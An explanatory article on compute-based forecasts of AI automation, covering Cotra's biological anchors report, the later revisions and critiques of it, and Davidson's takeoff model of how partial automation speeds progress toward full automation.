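# Compute-based forecasts of AI automation, and why they give very short timelines low probability

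## What is a compute-based forecast of AI automation?

A compute-based forecast of AI automation uses estimates of computing power to predict when AI could do most economically valuable work. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train such an AI, projects how much computation AI developers will be able to use in each coming year, and works out when that will be enough. The training requirement is very uncertain, so the forecast gives a probability for each year.

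The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a recent compute-based forecast by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, traces the approach to Hans Moravec. In 1988 he compared computers with the number of operations per second in a human brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010, a date he later moved to 2040. The modern models descend from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft written at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level mind, rather than to run one as Moravec had. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Cotra's calculation gave such AI a probability of about 47% before 2050 and 8% before 2030, and much of the later argument is about the 2030 figure.

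### Training compute and effective compute

Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a machine's speed. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. For example, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each fragment of training text requires about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. OpenAI used about 300 billion fragments. Multiplying these three numbers gives a training compute of about 3×10^23 FLOP. This total excludes inference compute, the computation used to run the finished model.

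These quantities differ so much that forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Three OOMs are a factor of 1,000. Epoch AI estimates that training PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, took about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, roughly one OOM more than GPT-3. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) gives 10^36 FLOP as its middle estimate for training, with 2020 methods, an AI that can do all cognitive work. That is about twelve and a half OOMs more than GPT-3.

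Researchers also find ways to get the same ability from less computation, which is called algorithmic progress. If a new method lets a developer match GPT-3 with 3×10^22 FLOP, algorithms have become ten times as efficient. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the improvement in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. In Davidson's example, one FLOP spent with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A training run of 10^26 physical FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10^27 effective FLOP, a figure that can only be interpreted if the reference year, here 2020, is known.

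Forecasters came to use compute as their measure because AI performance has improved fairly regularly as training compute has grown. *AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI study commissioned by Google DeepMind, states that once a task begins to show substantive progress with scaling, performance tends to keep improving predictably. If no model has made progress on a test, there is no trend to extend. Another reason is that many of the methods behind deep learning's successes had existed for decades and, as Epoch AI points out, became competitive only when researchers had more compute to run them on. Compute is also easy to count, whereas data and ideas don't come in standard units.

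A compute-based forecast measures progress in units of compute, but it can still attribute most of that progress to better software. In most simulations of the AI Futures Model, for example, most of the progress toward human-level AI comes from software. Epoch AI argues that the most important algorithmic innovations are those that let developers use more compute, but it allows that capabilities could improve faster than it projects if compute turns out not to be the bottleneck.

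### From a requirement to a date

The regularity doesn't specify how much compute human-level AI would take, which is the number a forecaster most needs. Epoch AI concedes that even on a view that emphasizes scaling, it is unclear how much more scaling would be needed. All the models in this family therefore treat the compute requirement, meaning the effective compute that would be enough, as unknown and spread probability over a wide range of values. Cotra took the range from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. The middle values of these comparisons run from about 10^28 to about 10^41 FLOP. AI Futures Project takes its range from trends in the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete.

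Write R for the requirement and C(t) for the effective compute in the largest training run of year t. Then

P(arrival by year t) = P(R ≤ C(t)).

The right-hand side is the share of the forecaster's probability that lies at or below the level the curve has reached.

According to figures from Davidson, the projection of available compute in Cotra's report puts transformative AI in 2043 if an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take about 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The year is 2050 if the requirement is 10^36 FLOP and 2062 if it is 10^39. The requirement is uncertain, so a forecaster who sees a 30% chance that 10^33 FLOP or less would be enough must, on this projection, also give a 30% chance of arrival by 2043. However fast compute grows, the chance of arrival by an early date can't exceed the probability the forecaster puts on requirements low enough to be met by then.

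The models draw the curve differently. Some forecasters keep it in physical FLOP and lower the requirement each year as algorithms improve. Davidson notes that this is equivalent to keeping the requirement fixed and letting effective compute rise. Cotra used single values for the growth rates. Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters, so the curve is also uncertain, and let it steepen as AI takes over part of the research.

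Underneath, the curve is a product:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

Cotra's assumptions for the years just after 2025, as summarized by Epoch AI, imply the following growth in one year. The calculation uses the midpoint of Cotra's range for algorithms.

| Component | Assumed pace | Factor per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | doubles every 2 years | 1.41 | 0.15 |
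| FLOP per dollar | doubles every 2.5 years | 1.32 | 0.12 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | doubles every 2 to 3 years | 1.32 | 0.12 |
| Effective compute | | 2.46 | 0.39 |

The factors multiply and the OOMs add. At this pace, a requirement ten times higher delays arrival by about two and a half years. Growth has been faster. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, cites Epoch AI estimates that physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold, or about 10.7-fold combined, allowing for rounding. At that rate, a requirement ten times higher delays arrival by about one year. The growth rate therefore affects both the forecast date and how far an error in the requirement shifts that date.

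Some forecasts divide these components further. Alexander's breakdown includes the length of the training run, since a developer that keeps the same chips busy for twice as long gets twice the compute. Davidson splits spending into the world's total spending on compute and the fraction of the world's compute that goes into the largest run. That fraction can grow quickly for a few years, but only up to a limit. Cotra also built in limits, capping spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP and assuming that hardware prices level off after six OOMs of improvement. Such limits slow the growth of compute, as in Davidson's figures above, where going from 10^33 to 10^36 takes seven years and the next three OOMs take twelve.

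### What the date is a date for

The arithmetic works for any target, and the sources use several. Cotra's was transformative AI, which Epoch AI explains as a single model that, once trained and run in many copies, would change the course of the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The calculation estimates the year in which a developer could afford to train such a model, and the impact would come later.

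Davidson forecasts the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can readily perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether as one system or as many narrow ones working together. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange the work, and that they could finish within a year if they made it a priority. Cognitive tasks include anything a person could do remotely and anything the brain does in a physical job, so part of a plumber's work counts. AGI is a somewhat higher bar than transformative AI, and in the simulations Davidson set the requirement for AGI one order of magnitude higher.

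To automate accountancy, in Davidson's sense, AI must be able to do an accountant's work and there must be enough inference compute to run it in place of every accountant, though Davidson finds that inference compute is rarely the bottleneck. Even then, accountants may keep their jobs for years. The milestone "AI could readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks" describes a capacity to replace people, and Davidson's model leaves out the lag between developing an AI and deploying it, including delays from regulation, caution and the slow reorganisation of firms.

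One of the main milestones the AI Futures Model forecasts, the Automated Coder, is much narrower. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as coding AI that a leading AI company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one or the other. Such a company might still need people to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill the group calls research taste and models separately. In the same update, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, gave mid-2028 as his median date for an Automated Coder. Cotra's median of about 2050 is for a different event, so the two-decade gap between the dates doesn't measure how much the forecasts disagree.

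The wording of a question can change the forecast a lot. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable.

A timeline is short here if arrival comes within about five years of the date of the forecast, so the same calendar year can be distant in one forecast and near in another. When Cotra wrote in July 2020, 2030 was almost a decade away. Davidson published in June 2023, and the main set of simulations reached a 10% chance of full automation by about August 2029, six years later. When AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025, 2030 was within the short range. Cotra's 8% probability of arrival before 2030 therefore covers a longer period than a short timeline, which would end in mid-2025. Cotra's year-by-year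 projection only starts in 2025.

### The assumption underneath

Compute-based forecasts assume, as Davidson openly states, that experts in 2020 could have trained AGI with the ideas and algorithms of the time if they had been given enough compute and two to five years to experiment with it. The amount needed may be absurdly large. Cotra's highest estimate, about 10^41 FLOP, is a guess at all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved. The premise is not unreasonable, because evolution found human intelligence by blind search, and a search on that scale should be able to find it again. Epoch AI treats the date this approach gives as a soft upper bound, since someone may find a method that needs less compute than training one enormous model by brute force.

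Under this premise, the model does not represent missing ideas separately. If present methods lack something essential, the model treats the lack as a higher compute requirement, and when a researcher supplies the idea, it treats that as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra reserved 10% of the probability for the case in which all the biological comparisons greatly underestimate the compute required. Some models also leave out data. Davidson lists the omission of data and training environments as a limitation that could make progress slower or faster than the model predicts. Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project moved a personal median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly to allow for data bottlenecks that the group's model does not represent.

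Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thought the premise misguided. According to Scott Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky expected a paradigm change too large to count as algorithmic progress, much as an aeroplane was out of reach in 1900 and feasible in 1920. Alexander replied in 2026 that no such change had come and that the scaling trends had mostly held. The nearest thing to a counterexample is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that this partly fits the scaling view, because many researchers had predicted that models would need to make better use of inference compute, and the training worked once models were large enough. But it also considers the breakthrough on several benchmarks the kind of jump that is hard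 to foresee from earlier results.

The record so far is decent evidence that effective compute is a workable measure of progress within the current approach. It is weaker evidence for the premise itself, because a forecaster can always respond to disappointing results by raising the estimate of how much compute is required, which makes the premise hard to disprove.

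## How did the biological anchors report get from brains to dates?

Cotra started from the human brain because it proves that general intelligence is possible, and because researchers can estimate, very roughly, how much computation it does. The transformative model Cotra pictured would raise economic growth from 3% a year to around 30%. In the September 2020 release note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux".

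### From brain computation to training FLOP

Cotra estimated that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Artificial networks may be less efficient than brains, so she estimated that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Epoch AI explains that for a language model, this is the time it takes to process three or four words.

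The report next estimated how many parameters a transformative model would have. In ordinary neural networks, each parameter accounts for between 1 and 100 operations every time the network runs. Cotra expected a transformative model to run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second, based on how fast people speak, read and react and how often synapses fire. A model doing 10^16 FLOP per second would then have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra's central estimate was 3×10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain and about 1,700 times the number of parameters in GPT-3.

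Larger networks need more training examples. From the behaviour of existing models, Cotra estimated that a network with P parameters needs roughly 1,700 × P^0.8 of them. The full formula is

training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8,

where F is the FLOP per subjective second and H is the effective horizon in subjective seconds. The effective horizon is how much activity a model must complete before it gets one useful training signal. A model that predicts the next word gets a signal after every word, while one that gets feedback only on finished novels might work for a subjective year or more per signal.

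Cotra thought that anything from one second to several years was plausible, called the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty, and divided the range into short, medium and long. The medium range has a middle value of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, and the calculation for it goes as follows:

- The model needs 1,700 × (3×10^14)^0.8, or about 6.5×10^14, examples. That is roughly two per parameter.
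- Each example takes 10^16 × 32,000, or 3.2×10^20, FLOP.
- Multiplying the two gives about 2×10^35 FLOP.

Cotra used a probability distribution for each input instead of a single value, and the resulting median is somewhat lower, about 3×10^34 FLOP. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, summarized the report for general readers. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he estimated that training such a model in 2021 would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth.

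### How long is the horizon?

Training compute is proportional to the horizon, and Cotra's default horizon was long. To speed up growth tenfold, a model would have to learn unfamiliar jobs or fields of research about as quickly as a person, and standard training is much slower than that. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2 trained on 7,000 subjective years of play, whereas human professionals need a few years. Evolution presumably selected animals for fast learning over many generations, each lasting months or years. Finding out which of two models learns better might also take months or years of subjective time.

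Developers can also shorten the horizon. They can reward behaviour that tends to pay off later, as parents praise a child for doing homework. They can also train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain the steps together. In Karnofsky's example, a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay by repeating that task, without training on complete essays. Some skills that matter over long periods may also be simple enough to learn from few examples. The Dota bot played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about twenty.

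Cotra also tried a mixture of horizons, in which a fixed share of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to skills with a 32-year horizon. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%, a difference that multiplies the compute needed for training by more than 100,000. Nobody had data to determine the share. According to Karnofsky, the report's technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis, and some thought training for the important tasks would take much less compute than Cotra assumed.

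### The other three anchors

The three horizon ranges give three neural network anchors. The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation and a horizon of one to 32 years, but sets the parameter count at 7.5×10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that code for large brains, and researchers might find a similar shortcut. This anchor's median is 3×10^33 FLOP.

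Cotra doubted that researchers could do this soon. If the genome set the number of examples, training a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person would have cost only about $2 million in 2020. By the neural network formula, it would have cost about $200 million, so it was no surprise that nobody had done it. Researchers had tried various ways to make models learn such skills quickly, without success, and Cotra counted this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

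For the human lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10^15 FLOP per second by the billion seconds between birth and age 32. The product, 10^24 FLOP, was only about ten times the training compute of AlphaStar, a 2019 system that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra then multiplied this estimate by 1,000, partly because machines learn from much more data than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job. Babies may also be born with knowledge from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like.

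The evolution anchor covers the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Together they would perform 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over roughly 10^16 seconds of evolution.

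| Anchor | What sets the estimate | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | brain computation to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes per signal | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | as many parameters as bytes in the genome | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per signal | 3×10^34 | 30% |
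| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per signal | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | more than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime figure also accounts for the fact that no one had yet trained a transformative model. Cotra reasoned that if 10^24 FLOP were enough, some company would already have done so, since AlphaStar cost only about $1 million and many firms could have spent far more. Cotra ruled out requirements below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27, with the largest reductions at the low end. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime distribution and moved its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. The short-horizon distribution lost about 10%, and the others hardly changed.

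### The weights and the reserved 10%

Cotra presented the weights as judgements. Cotra first estimated a 90% chance that the amount of compute in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough. For the long-horizon anchor, Cotra estimated 80%, but could see how someone might say a third. The medium-horizon anchor got the largest weight because shortcuts seemed likely to cut a horizon of months to hours or days, but less likely to cut it to seconds.

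The remaining 10% is for the possibility that every anchor is too low. Cotra kept it small because machine learning had already matched some animal abilities, such as recognizing objects, with vastly less computation than evolution used. By Cotra's estimate, AlphaStar's entire training run took less computation than all animal brains perform in one second. Evolution was also wasteful, because population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, regardless of computational efficiency, and luck often decides which animals survive. Cotra thought that reserving 25% would be defensible but couldn't see a case for 50%. The report assumes that transformative AI doesn't arrive this century if every anchor is too low, so its forecast can't exceed 90% by 2100.

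Cotra then combined the distributions in proportion to their weights. Epoch AI's review of published timelines gives the combined range as 10^24 FLOP, at the low end of the lifetime anchor, to 10^52 FLOP, at the high end of the evolution anchor, a span of 28 orders of magnitude.

Adding distributions in this way treats the anchors as rival hypotheses, one of which is roughly right. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman's April 2020 review of a draft, mainly criticizes this approach. A statistician could instead treat the anchors as imprecise measurements of the same quantity and average them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The combined estimate would be narrower than any single anchor's and would give less probability to very early and very late dates. But the anchors' medians differ by a factor of 10^13, which is hard to attribute to measurement error, so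 Cotra's choice seems more reasonable. With her method, the probability of an early date depends heavily on the weight given to the anchors that require the least compute.

### When could anyone afford it?

The second half of the report is a projection from 2025 to 2100. Cotra expected spending on training to jump between 2020 and 2025 and to grow more slowly afterwards.

The forecast starts with a training run costing $1 billion in 2025, when a dollar would buy 4×10^17 FLOP, for a total of 4×10^26 FLOP. Spending then grows and hardware improves at the rates given earlier. Cotra caps spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which grows at 3% a year in the forecast, and hardware at 10^24 FLOP per dollar. By 2030 the largest run would use about 9×10^27 FLOP, just under the median for the lifetime anchor and about a thousandth of the median for the short-horizon anchor.

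Better algorithms reduce the compute required. Cotra set the rate of algorithmic progress separately for each anchor and limited the total improvement to between two and five orders of magnitude, with the highest limits for the anchors that required the most compute.

| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Median requirement by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 3.5 years | 10^26 FLOP |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 3×10^29 FLOP |
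| Genome | 3 years | 3×10^30 FLOP |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 3×10^31 FLOP |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10^34 FLOP |
| Evolution | 2 years | 10^36 FLOP |

Epoch AI reports that these inputs give a probability of arrival of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In a later post, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled a figure of about 15% by 2036.

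A separate projection, in Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, shows how spread out the anchors are. It extrapolates the training compute of the largest models without any algorithmic progress, and its central estimate passes the median of one anchor by 2040, three by 2050, five by 2060 and all six by 2080.

Cotra describes the model as probably too aggressive for the next few years, because obstacles such as regulation could hold up a project that has enough compute. She considers it probably too conservative beyond about fifty years, because researchers may well have found other routes to transformative AI by then.

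### The 2022 revision

Two years later Cotra moved the median a decade earlier, to 2040. The revised probabilities were 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 (more than double the previous estimate) and 60% by 2050.

One reason was a lower bar for what counts as transformative. Cotra had also come to find it more plausible that short-horizon training would be enough, which shifts weight toward a requirement of 10^31 FLOP and away from 3×10^34 or 10^38. And AI had progressed surprisingly fast since 2020. Considerations that favored later dates included possible regulation and the huge investments training would require.

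The new numbers are personal probabilities, though Epoch AI notes that Cotra still derived them from the same model. Part of the shift comes from a lower bar, which changes the event being forecast and so isn't evidence that AI is developing faster. Cotra's change of mind about horizons should influence other people's forecasts more, because it concerns the input that Cotra had called the most uncertain, and it shows how much changing that judgement can move the forecast.

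### Why should a brain or evolution bound the cost?

Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) presents the objection that an AI algorithm need not be anywhere near as efficient as the brain's, in which case forecasters can learn little from the brain's computation about how much computation it would take to train an AI. It gives examples of technologies that differ from their biological counterparts. Aeroplanes don't flap their wings, cars don't have leg muscles, and a telescope forms images in the same way as an eye but differs from it by many orders of magnitude in every respect that matters.

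Cotra had some evidence of a connection. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the report, had compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. The technologies tended to be worse by a factor of 10 to 1,000 in energy use and 1,000 to 100,000 in manufacturing cost. Those gaps are wide, but small compared with a range of 28 orders of magnitude. However, the comparison was brief and didn't include anything much like a mind.

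The case for an upper bound on training computation is stronger than the case for a lower one, since a search as large as evolution's should be able to find human intelligence again. Karnofsky even considers the evolution anchor very conservative, because machine learning progresses much faster than natural selection. No similar argument shows that training must take at least as much computation as a human childhood, since an algorithm that learns better than a child would need less. Cotra doubted that such a low requirement was realistic because machine learning consistently needs many more examples than people do, artifacts tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and no company had yet trained a transformative model cheaply. These reasons make a very low requirement unlikely but don't rule it out.

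*A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out, however, that Cotra's formula for the upper bound omits the computation needed to simulate an environment. Animals evolved in a physical world that already existed, but anyone repeating the process on a computer would have to simulate one. Cotra expected an environment to take much less computation than the agents in it. That is plausible for a game or a coding exercise, but less obviously true for a world rich enough to select for intelligence among animals with brains like those of worms, which take very little computation to simulate.

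### What happens without the extreme anchors?

The forecast hardly depends on counting nematodes, the part of the method that critics found strange. The three anchors with the lowest medians have a combined weight of 35%, and the long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor and the reserve have another 35%. The medium-horizon anchor falls between these two groups. In the 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that the model's estimates barely change if only the medium-horizon anchor is kept.

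That is reassuring about the median, but it can't be quite right for the earliest dates. The projection reaches about 10^28 FLOP in 2030, and the medium-horizon median is more than a million times higher. Algorithmic progress closes only part of that gap by then. Much of the 8% must therefore come from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, and dropping both would lower the 2030 figure even if the median stayed the same.

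Alexander also compares the horizons with later results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. By early 2026, AI systems could do most tasks that take a person seconds, were making progress on tasks that take hours, and were close to doing tasks that take a day. These systems had not transformed the economy, so Alexander considers the shortest horizon ruled out. A horizon of years also seems unlikely, since people can divide most long projects into shorter pieces.

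METR's measure is only loosely comparable to Cotra's horizon. METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's horizon is the amount of activity behind each training signal. A model can learn from signals that arrive every few seconds and still finish a task that takes hours. Cotra's short-horizon anchor depends on that possibility, so success on hour-long tasks isn't evidence against it.

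### Does the result depend on Moore's law?

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the report, for all its detail, rested on a single assumption, that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law is the long-running trend toward more transistors on a chip, but here it means the falling price of computation. If that price falls for long enough, even a training run on the scale of evolution becomes affordable, and the details of the anchors matter much less.

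Cotra's inputs support this for the later part of the century. By 2100, 1% of the largest economy's GDP would be roughly $2 trillion. At 10^24 FLOP per dollar, that buys 2×10^36 FLOP, enough for the median of every anchor, including evolution. If the price of computation instead stayed at its assumed 2025 level, the same money would buy about 8×10^29 FLOP, enough for the medians of only the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which have a combined weight of 25%. The median of the medium-horizon anchor would require about 40 times as much.

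Alexander replied in the Astral Codex Ten retrospective that continued hardware progress is one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth. The model is still useful given those assumptions, because it calculates when transformative AI would arrive. Alexander added that AGI seems on track to come before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the issue won't have mattered much.

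Computing prices could easily fail to fall by another six orders of magnitude, and most of the report's probability for late in the century depends on that fall. The comparison with a meteor strike, which is very unlikely, therefore understates the risk to the forecast. The early dates depend much less on falling prices. Between 2025 and 2030, the assumed trend makes computation only four times cheaper, which is little compared with the uncertainty about how much computation is required. So the objection is a good reason to doubt the 78% for 2100, but it has little bearing on the 8% for 2030.

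Alexander did accept the broader point that a model with many parts can depend on one or two inputs its author has hardly examined. Nostalgebraist had briefly mentioned algorithmic progress as a second example, and Cotra's numbers for it turned out to be the furthest from what happened.

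## How do models get from partial to full automation?

In Cotra's projection, spending grows and hardware and algorithms improve at preset rates until a developer can afford to train a transformative model. The projection leaves out the effect that weaker AI systems could have on this progress. An AI that could do a fifth of the world's office work would attract a great deal of investment, and some of the work it could do would be AI research.

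Two later models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE, 2025), add this feedback. Both replace Cotra's single threshold with a curve, so AI can do a growing share of tasks as effective compute rises.

### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson estimated the length of takeoff, the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Each task is weighted by its economic value in 2020. Davidson chose 20% as a compromise, because one success, such as self-driving vehicles, might account for 5%, and AI that could do 50% might already be transforming the economy. World output is about $100 trillion a year and workers receive about half of it, so AI at the 20% level could add roughly $10 trillion a year.

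The length of takeoff depends on the effective FLOP gap, which is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20%. Davidson's best guess is 4 orders of magnitude, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. If AGI takes 10^36 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, a gap of that size means that AI that can do 20% of the tasks takes 10^32 FLOP.

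There is little evidence for this number. The largest training run Davidson considered used about 3×10^24 FLOP, which is about 11.5 OOMs below 10^36, so the gap can be at most that wide. Davidson also judged that a run of 10^27 effective FLOP, about 300 times larger, would still fall short of automating 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to 9 OOMs.

Davidson looked at how quickly ability grows with compute. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from doing 20% of cognitive work to doing 100%, a gap of about 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute. Human brains suggest a smaller gap. A brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points, and extending that trend to a brain ten times larger gives 120 more points, which seems enough to go from 20% to 100%. A model ten times larger might need 100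 times the training compute, so the gap would be 2 OOMs. But AI abilities are more uneven than people's. A system can be excellent at some tasks and hopeless at others, so it could reach 20% long before it reached 100%.

The gap could also be narrower because a firm often has to rearrange the rest of a job to automate part of it, and an AI good enough to justify that change may be close to doing the whole job. But if training with a horizon of seconds is enough for the first 20% of tasks and the rest require a horizon of months, the gap is more than 5 OOMs, because training compute is proportional to the horizon.

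No AI was near the 20% level in 2023, so Davidson could not check these guesses against direct measurements. Four orders of magnitude is a reasonable middle value, but the range is wide enough that takeoff could last anywhere from months to more than a decade.

### Why research needs ever more effort

To work out how fast developers would cross the gap, Davidson needed to know how research effort turns into better chips and algorithms. The model uses a rule from economics, the semi-endogenous growth model, in which each improvement makes the next one harder to find:

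growth rate of efficiency = r × growth rate of cumulative research spending.

For hardware, r is about 5, so each doubling of cumulative research spending brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Davidson estimated this value from the historical growth of chip performance and research budgets. For software, r is about 1.25, but that estimate is based on much less reliable data.

For example, suppose the world has put a million researcher-years into AI algorithms. With r at 1.25, algorithmic efficiency doubles when the total reaches 1.74 million, which takes another 740,000 researcher-years. The next doubling takes about 1.3 million more. A workforce of constant size would therefore make slower and slower progress. Davidson expected cumulative spending on software research to grow by about 25% a year once investment picked up, which would double efficiency every 2.2 years. If AI could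 also do the research, the total effort could grow much faster than the number of human researchers.

### How much does partial automation help?

The web page *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. A production function is a formula for the output that a given set of inputs can produce. Davidson's divide the work into tasks and combine them in this way, leaving out machinery for now:

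output = (average over all tasks of (work done on the task)^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ (rho) measures how well doing more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When ρ is negative, a shortage of any task limits total output, and the more negative ρ is, the stronger the bottleneck. Davidson's best guess is −0.5.

Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks. The people who did them move to the other half, so twice as many people work on each remaining task. If AI keeps up with them on its own half, output doubles. Developers could also run far more AIs than there are people, and output would rise further, but only until the human half became the bottleneck. If AI automates a share x of the tasks, the gain in output is at least

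1 / (1 − x),

and, with an unlimited number of AIs, at most

1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ).

With ρ at −0.5, the exponent in the second formula is 3.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain in output | Largest gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

Even an unlimited supply of AIs that can do 20% of the tasks doesn't quite double output. The large gains come when AIs can do a much larger share of the tasks. The same formula applies to research, so in this model AI speeds up its own development only modestly until it can do a large part of the research.

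The full version also assigns a fixed share of tasks to machines and equipment, and neither people nor AIs can do those tasks. Davidson guesses that if an unlimited number of AIs did all cognitive work, but the world had no more machines than before, output would rise about sixfold and progress in hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the computing power for experiments takes the place of machinery, so a shortage of chips could still slow the AIs doing the research.

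### From eight years to three

Davidson began with a toy version of the model that ignores any help from AI. Effective compute in the largest training run at first grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year, partly because developers can devote a larger share of the world's AI chips to one run. When they can't increase that share further, growth falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year. At an average of about 0.5 OOMs a year, crossing a 4-OOM gap takes eight years.

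The full model has a more careful treatment of how human investment grows, and it includes more bottlenecks. With these changes, takeoff lasts about 12 years without help from AI. To account for AI's help, the program calculates the effective compute in the largest training run at each step, determines which tasks AI can now do, and updates output, spending and the pace of research accordingly. This feedback shortens takeoff by a factor of roughly 2.5, to about five years.

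These figures use a single best guess for every input. In Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis, which ran 10,000 simulations with random inputs, the median fell to about three years for two reasons. First, Davidson redrew any set of inputs which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This ruled out many cases that combine a low requirement with a wide gap, and lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. Second, the simulations allow for AI research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy, in which case AI may already be doing much of the research when takeoff begins.

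| Percentile | Year AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | Length of takeoff in the simulations, years | Davidson's own estimate of takeoff, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 20 |

Each column is a separate distribution, so a row doesn't describe a single scenario. The simulated takeoff lengths include only the runs that reach full automation by 2100. Davidson's own estimates are more spread out, because progress might jump suddenly near the human level (Davidson put the chance of a substantial jump at about 6%) and the model leaves out delays in deploying AI and reassigning workers.

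Most of the acceleration comes shortly before full automation. Ten years before full automation, algorithms take a median of 2.9 years to double in efficiency. This falls to 1.2 years two years before, and to about ten weeks in the final year. World output goes from doubling every 21 years to doubling in about eight months, although Davidson thinks the output figures are too high because they leave out deployment lags.

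The length of takeoff depends most on the requirement for AGI and second most on the effective FLOP gap. A low requirement leaves less room for a wide gap. It also means takeoff begins while the largest run still uses a small fraction of the world's chips, so developers can cross much of the gap by raising that fraction. When Davidson repeated the simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, the median date for full automation fell to 2033 and the median takeoff to 1.7 years.

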